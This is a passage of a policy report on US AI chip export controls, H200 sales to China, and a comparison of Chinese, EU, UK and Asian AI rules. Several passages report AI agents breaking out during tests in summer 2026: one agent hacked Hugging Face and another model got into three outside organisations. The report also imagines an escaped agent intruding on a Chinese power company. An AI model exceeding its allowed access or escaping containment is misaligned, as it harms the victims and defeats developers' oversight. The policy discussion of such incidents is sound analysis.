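The programme could help safety if its cybersecurity rules make chips and model weights harder to steal in the buyer's country. But the published criteria don't specifically include testing the models for dangerous abilities. Faster licence reviews could also leave officials less time to check where the chips will go.

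### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department partnership with friendly countries on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States hosted the partnership's second summit in June 2026, where 35 countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement", according to the Wilson Center. They discussed secure infrastructure, mineral and chip supplies, and common standards. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports.

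Besides trade, the White House's plan called for allies to adopt American export controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies are not allowed to sell it. If allies refused, the White House was prepared to use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology.

The Wilson Center's account of Pax Silica doesn't mention any promise to match American controls. It is easier for countries to sign a statement about opportunity than to adopt export controls that make them lose sales. Those losses fall heavily on the few countries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make advanced chipmaking machines. These countries also have less reason to accept the losses while American companies are selling AI chips to China.

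### How a chip could prove where it is

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China or to a Chinese company's branches in most other countries, and officials normally refuse to grant one. But the government has no easy way to find a chip once it has left a legitimate buyer's warehouse.

The plan's answer is to explore location checks. One method uses the time that a message takes to travel:

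1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The round trip between Singapore and Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 45 milliseconds, so a chip in Beijing would fail.

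The method is fairly rough. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, so a chip that is where its owner says it is may sometimes fail. Someone who extracted the key could respond from another machine. A chip that is never online can't respond at all, although that would be suspicious. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the chip would still pass every test.

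Location checks on advanced chips remain optional. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software to show customers where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. The Commerce Department has issued two important chip rules since the plan, in January and November 2026. Neither the January rule's conditions for selling to China nor the November rule's main changes include a location check.

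### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The plan also calls for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies on enforcement and to monitor chips more closely in countries where smuggling is likely. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for this work. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that his enforcement unit was "overburdened". He asked for another $215 million, which would bring the budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers, according to Legis1.

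At the same hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, questioned Kessler about guidance from May that seemed to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips even if they got them through smuggling or loopholes. If that reading is right, the guidance weakens the controls considerably, because a buyer faces little risk once it has the chips.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia has since set up a board committee to oversee export controls, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

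A Chinese developer doesn't have to smuggle anything if it can rent computing power abroad. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with this in two main ways:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.
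- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report what they do.

The rule closes an obvious gap, but it depends on data centres finding out who really owns their customers. A Chinese company that rents through several small foreign firms could be hard to recognise.

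It also shows how the plan's two aims conflict. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre now faces more paperwork for American chips, which makes Chinese ones more attractive. The exemption reduces this problem by letting American cloud companies build there more easily. That helps the export programme, but a government that wants its own computing power may not like it.

The same rule formally ended Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and had announced in May 2025 that it would drop it.

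### The missing limits on chipmaking parts

China can also avoid the controls by making its own chips. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the most important chipmaking machines, but the White House pointed out that they don't control many of the machines' "sub-systems". A machine that prints circuits, for example, needs lasers, precision optics and vacuum equipment. A Chinese company that can buy these parts has less to invent when it builds its own machine.

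The plan's one action on chipmaking equipment is for the Commerce Department to write new controls on sub-systems. In August 2026 the Wilson Center found that the administration had made no major revision to the equipment controls it inherited from Biden. The November rule changes the checks that chip factories make on companies that order advanced chips from them, but its summary has nothing on sub-systems. New controls would work poorly unless Japan and European countries joined in, because their companies make many of the parts.

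### The H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall within the American limits on sales to China. The administration blocked it in April 2025 and then changed its mind. The main events since then are:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales, with 15% of the revenue going to the government |
| September 2025 | China bans its companies from buying Nvidia's chips |
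| December 8, 2025 | Trump announces sales of the much stronger H200, with a 25% cut for the government |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review |
| July 2026 | Kessler tells Congress that Nvidia has shipped "very few" H200s |
| August 2026 | China lets in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them |

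The January rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) sets out nine conditions for an export licence. These are the most important:

- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that those customers need.
- The processing power exported must not exceed half of what American customers have received from the same type of chip. If they have received two million H200s, China can get one million.
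- The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a sample of them, before export.

The last condition, testing in the United States, helps the government collect its money. A company in Taiwan makes the chips, so they count as imports when they arrive for testing, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

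The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the cap on volume would allow just under one million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make in 2026, so using the whole allowance would have more than tripled China's supply of such chips.

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public in November. BIS approved 879,868. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list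 only after BIS had cleared their licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Far fewer chips have reached China than were approved. The records mark the approvals as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile because an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion would buy only a fraction of 600,000.

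*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China had also told companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping and didn't say whether it would start again.

### Do the sales fit the plan?

The sales don't violate any of the plan's recommended actions, because the two on AI chips concern enforcement and neither limits how powerful a chip China may buy. But the sales contradict the reason for those actions. The White House wrote that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", and it offered American technology to countries willing to join an alliance, a group that doesn't include China.

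The administration defends H200 sales to China on the grounds that the chip is no longer Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Kessler as saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and reports his view that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The plan doesn't mention an exception for older chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that the H200 still has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory) than Huawei's best chip.

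Many in Congress were unconvinced, including Republicans. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review such sales, as it does arms sales, and would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

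The best argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on America. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to switch. Nvidia can spend the revenue on research, and Huawei loses customers it needs to improve. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) cites China's ban on buying Nvidia's chips as evidence that Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips, and concludes that the American export ban was giving China what it wanted.

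The argument also depends on how many chips Huawei can make. White House officials reportedly believed that Huawei would make "a few million" of one leading chip in 2026, and that its CloudMatrix 384 system matched one of Nvidia's best. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disputed this in a letter, pointing out that Huawei gets such results by linking more of its weaker chips. CloudMatrix uses 384 chips, while the Nvidia system uses 72. In an earlier letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had cited Kessler's own estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Selling H200s would add little to China's computing power if Huawei could make millions of chips, but could add a great deal if it could make only a few hundred thousand.

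Opponents of chip sales to China think computing power is the one thing China lacks. The Council on Foreign Relations calls chip controls the only American policy capable of slowing China's progress in AI. The Institute for Progress estimated that America would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power made in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unlimited. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how one measures the newest chips. The second range also assumes unlimited sales, which the January rule didn't allow.

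The number of chips sold matters more than the decision to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important difference is between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million, because training the biggest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and developers need many more for research and for serving customers. By that standard, the 879,868 chips approved were a large number, but deliveries so far were probably small.

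The main weakness of the dependence argument is that America would have to sell China a lot of chips to make it dependent, and those chips would help it catch up. Beijing can also choose a middle course that suits it better. It seems to have done so by letting its leading companies have enough H200s to be useful and keeping the rest out so that Huawei would still have customers. If dependence were the aim, controls on chipmaking sub-systems would be essential, because a country that can't make good chips has to keep buying them. The administration has approved the chip sales but has not yet announced those controls.

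The chip sales matter for safety partly because several leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, publish their models' weights. With more chips, these developers could release stronger open models sooner, which could give American defenders less time to prepare.

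## How other governments' strategies compare

Chinese companies that buy American chips are subject to Chinese law, and American developers with European customers must follow both European and American law. The safety of frontier models therefore depends partly on governments outside the United States.

The European Union, China and Britain all want more computing power and wider use of AI, as the White House does. They disagree about whether the law should require developers to test frontier models, show someone the results and report accidents. The European Union imposes such duties. China also has binding rules, but they mostly concern the content AI services provide to the public. Britain relies on voluntary testing, as the American federal government does.

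| | United States (federal) | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Global dominance in AI | AI throughout the economy; more access for developing countries | Trustworthy AI, and more computing power in Europe | Fastest adoption in the G7; a stake in frontier AI |
| Who must test a model, and what triggers the duty? | Nobody; developers can volunteer | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Nobody; developers can volunteer |
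| Who sees the results? | Developers and federal agencies; little is public | The internet regulator | The EU's AI Office | Developers and the AI Security Institute, which publishes some |
| Can the state stop a release? | No general power, but it has used an export control | Yes, for public services in China | No approval needed, but it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No general power |
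| Must developers report incidents? | No general duty | Serious cyber incidents, under general rules | Yes, for the largest models | No general duty |
| Open-weight models | Encouraged | Encouraged | Less paperwork, but full safety duties for the largest | No special rules |

### China's appeal to other countries

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at a conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the American plan. It is a 13-point appeal to all countries with no lead agencies, budgets or deadlines, whereas the White House gave American agencies 103 tasks. The Chinese plan calls AI an "international public good", offers developing countries help with data centres and training, and treats the United Nations as the main channel for global rules.

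In the tenth point, which contains most of the safety content, China says countries should assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into tiers by danger, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Like the White House, it also wants more spending on research that makes AI easier to interpret. In another point, it suggests platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This would save a lot of repeated testing, but it requires trust, and CAISI and DeepSeek couldn't agree on how many months DeepSeek's V4 model was behind American models.

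None of the 13 points binds anyone, including China.

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds "starkly contrasting visions" in the American and Chinese plans, and notes that the American one describes partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. The plans do differ in tone, but China is pursuing its interests too. It is short of advanced chips, so it would gain if other countries agreed to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also has more support at the UN, where every country has a vote, than among the few countries that make chipmaking machines.

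China added two more international plans in July 2026. One, from its main economic planning agency and other departments, covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other, on ethics, calls for tiered control of risks throughout an AI system's life, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Each country is to act "in light of" its own conditions, so every government is free to decide how much to do.

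### "AI Plus" and China's binding rules

China's main domestic AI strategy focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear exactly what those percentages measure. The policy has the same starting point as the American plan, in which the White House called slow adoption the main bottleneck.

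China also has binding rules, and the most important for developers is registration. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company needs to register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its model, or hires someone to do it, against a national standard with 31 listed risks. These include content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright.
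2. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and has to show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable.
3. It gives the model at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse and has to get refusals on at least 95%. On a second set of harmless questions, the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.
4. It submits the results to the local internet regulator, which passes them to the national one. The regulators can run their own tests, ask for changes or decline to register the service.

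Unlike the United States, China therefore requires companies to pass a test before a public launch. But the 31 risks the test covers are mostly about content, so a model can do well on it and still be good at breaking into computers.

The rules also exempt companies that use a model only internally or offer it only abroad. Publishing a model's weights on an American website isn't clearly a service to the Chinese public either, so registration may do little for foreigners who download Chinese models.

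Since September 2025, China has also required two kinds of labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video: a notice that people can see or hear, and a hidden label in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. By comparison, the American plan deals with deepfakes only in court. Labels help more with ordinary confusion than with determined fraud, since someone can strip the hidden data or use a foreign model.

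Chinese officials take frontier risks seriously in other documents. The second version of a national safety framework, published in September 2025, discusses the risks that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. However, the framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

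The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it regulates uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The ninth prohibition, which applies from December 2026, covers tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. xAI went to court in Minnesota to defend such tools.

A separate chapter on general-purpose models presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers many more models. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, and a developer can try to show that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. This makes the rule less likely to go out of date than a fixed threshold would be.

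The developer of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not from these five duties if their model has systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe has the same duties as OpenAI. Enforcing them would be harder, since a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

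### The code of practice

The EU AI Act says little about how much testing is enough. The details are in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company decides in advance which levels of risk it would find unacceptable, tests the model against them, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It sends the AI Office a report on the model at release. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some less urgent cases.

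This is similar to the accord that six companies signed at the White House, except that a regulator receives the results. It also has a similar weakness, because the company still largely decides what risk is acceptable.

Following the code gives a company good evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The Commission hasn't yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

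### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

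The EU has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The unit covers every large developer that sells in Europe, so it will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman reminded companies that "in extreme cases" the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

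The first real test of the EU's AI rules concerns the summer's break-ins, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies about the incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The office had already seen documents that the companies gave it voluntarily and found them insufficient.

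Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The likely problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. The Commission can answer that, under the Act, developers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the exemption applies, Europe's binding law will have the same gap as America's voluntary review.

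### Simplification, delays and the AI Continent plan

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. One reason was that the standards weren't ready. The European Parliament timeline shows that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

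Critics of the Act wanted more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She has a point that delaying a bad rule doesn't improve it. But the delays matter much less for frontier safety, because they left the duties for the largest models in force.

The EU is also trying to build more AI of its own. Its AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, covers infrastructure, data, skills, adoption and trustworthy AI. A year later, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* counted 19 "AI factories", which give startups and researchers time on public supercomputers, and €1 billion earmarked to get businesses and governments to use AI. Larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, are still to come. Each would probably need a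 few hundred megawatts at most, while OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8,000 megawatts at a single campus in Ohio.

### Britain's plan and its dashboard

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which has 50 actions, in January 2025, six months before the American plan. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that ministers had completed 38 of them. They had designated five "AI Growth Zones" for data centres, opened the Isambard-AI public supercomputer in Bristol, and set up a unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. They had also committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030.

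Britain's 76% and the American plan's 7% measure different things. The American figure comes from the Wilson Center, an outside auditor that counted only actions it could confirm were complete. The British government graded itself, and some of the commitments it met were to start something. In the same progress report, it says the Growth Zones still have to go from "designation to delivery".

Britain's claims of progress are easier to check because the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan dashboard* (2026) shows the status of each action. A reader who doubts that an action is complete at least knows which claim to dispute. AI.gov gives no status for any of the 103 American actions.

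### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up its testing institute in 2023 and, like the US government, later dropped "safety" from its name. In 2025 ministers gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. By January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models. It also studies how persuasive AI is, funds alignment research, and chairs the international network of government testers.

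The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Its influence comes from its competence, which gives companies a reason to cooperate, and from its ability to raise concerns. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks of AI (AI Security Institute, 2026), and the government published the letter the next day.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes two main warnings from the UK institute's leaders: there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They also worried that AI is already helping to build AI. For instance, OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

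It's hard to imagine CAISI publishing such a letter after the administration's halt to its reports.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded with a proposal for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The "Manchester Compact" would have four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
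2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Countries could adopt the second and third together, as the EU largely has. The first is more of a research goal, since Britain's own institute says nobody knows how to guarantee it. Governments could still act on part of it, for example by requiring developers to monitor their agents and be able to shut them down. The fourth would be difficult for any country that allows open-weight releases of the most capable models.

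Burnham wants an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to act sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The institute will publish technical proposals before the G20 meets in Miami.

Britain is asking other countries for commitments that its own law doesn't contain. A parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation in September, but Burnham thinks international principles should come first, and he has no timetable for a bill. A cybersecurity bill now in Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Like the American incident law, it applies to the victims of an attack, not to a developer whose model caused one.

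The order is defensible because Britain is a small market for AI, and a developer might respond to strict national rules by releasing its models there late. But an international agreement could take years, and *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the institute already sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) also points out that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

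### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that aims to make the country a good place to develop and use AI. The law created a strategy office under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no fines. Developers are expected to cooperate but don't have to test models or report incidents. Japan has also had an AI safety institute since 2024 that writes guides to testing. No rule restricts open-weight models.

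South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria. Their developers must identify and reduce risks, have a system for handling incidents, and give the results to the science ministry. The Act's structure is close to the EU's, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

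India decided in November 2025 that it didn't need a general AI law yet. Its guidelines rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a planned database of AI incidents, and its safety institute is a network of universities and other bodies. The government puts more effort into widening access to AI, mainly by renting chips cheaply to startups and researchers. Its one strict rule, in force since February 2026, requires online platforms to label AI-generated content and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order.

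### The American position in international bodies

The American plan has one action on international governance. The White House complained that the UN, the G7, the G20 and others had too often pushed "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It also worried that Chinese companies were shaping standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce Departments are to argue for rules that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. On export controls, the White House prefers agreements among a few countries to relying on treaty bodies. This is sensible because large bodies often need everyone's consent, which lets a single member block a new control.

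The Atlantic Council welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies. But the United States has to take part in them to do that, and its record of participation since the plan is mixed.

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have moved away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park, was about extreme risks, while the third, in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In early February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. China had specifically supported that panel in its 2025 plan.

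India hosted the next summit later that month. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, and offered other countries American technology instead. Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, along with more than 80 other countries, including China. The declaration mostly concerns wider access to AI and its benefits, and its commitments are voluntary. The administration therefore seems willing to sign a joint statement that promotes adoption and creates no duties.

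This is a bad sign for the parts of the Manchester Compact that involve outside checks and reporting. But Trump has since accepted some of the same ideas at home, in the companies' accord, and Burnham could present the compact as an international version of that accord.

### The talks with China

The plan didn't propose talks with China about AI safety, although there was a small precedent from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

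Trump took this further in 2026. After he met Xi in September, Axios reported that the two governments would start a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

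The incident channel could be very useful if, for example, an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might think it was an attack. A quick message could explain the accident and help them stop the intrusion. Such an accident is plausible after the break-ins of summer 2026.

The channel works only if each government knows what its own companies' models have done. Without a federal reporting requirement, the US government might learn about an American company's accident from the Chinese government. In this respect, a domestic reporting requirement would help the talks with China more than another summit would.

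The promise of human control is weaker for now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" is also vague enough that it could technically cover an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes because the software recommended them. Neither country has offered a way to check what the other's weapons do, and inspecting software is much harder than counting missiles.

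Even so, the talks already go beyond the plan's view of China as a competitor to outpace. They resemble the shared guardrails that Guest and O'Brien recommended in their response to the plan. The administration is still competing with China, and chip controls and the talks can continue together, as military competition and arms control did during the Cold War.

### Where the strategies agree and differ

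Governments have copied one another's methods for expanding computing capacity. The United States offers federal land, Britain has Growth Zones, the EU plans gigafactories, and India offers cheap chips. All four also want hospitals, businesses and public offices to adopt AI faster. The American plan's emphasis on building and adoption is therefore fairly ordinary, but its scale is unusual because most of the frontier developers and much of the money are American.

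Voluntary testing has spread too. The United States, Britain, Japan and India all have institutes that test models or write testing methods. Their work gives governments expertise they would need to regulate later, but the institutes have no power over developers, who can decline a test.

Binding duties are the main difference. The White House objects that they slow developers down. Europe has the strictest law and few frontier developers, but it was already behind before any of the AI Act's duties took effect, and smaller capital markets and expensive electricity are at least as plausible as causes. The duties haven't driven away the leading American companies, which still sell in Europe and most of which signed the code of practice.

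American users probably benefit from the evaluations that companies do for the EU's AI Office, because the companies don't train a separate, less safe version of a model for the United States. The benefit is limited because the reports go to the European Commission, which can take a model off the European market but not the American one.

Most of these rules also take effect too late to address the danger that most worries Britain's institute, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, before releasing it publicly. China's registration rule exempts internal use, and the EU's main checks apply at release. California's SB 53 covers internal use as well, but it is one of the state laws that the White House asked Congress to override.
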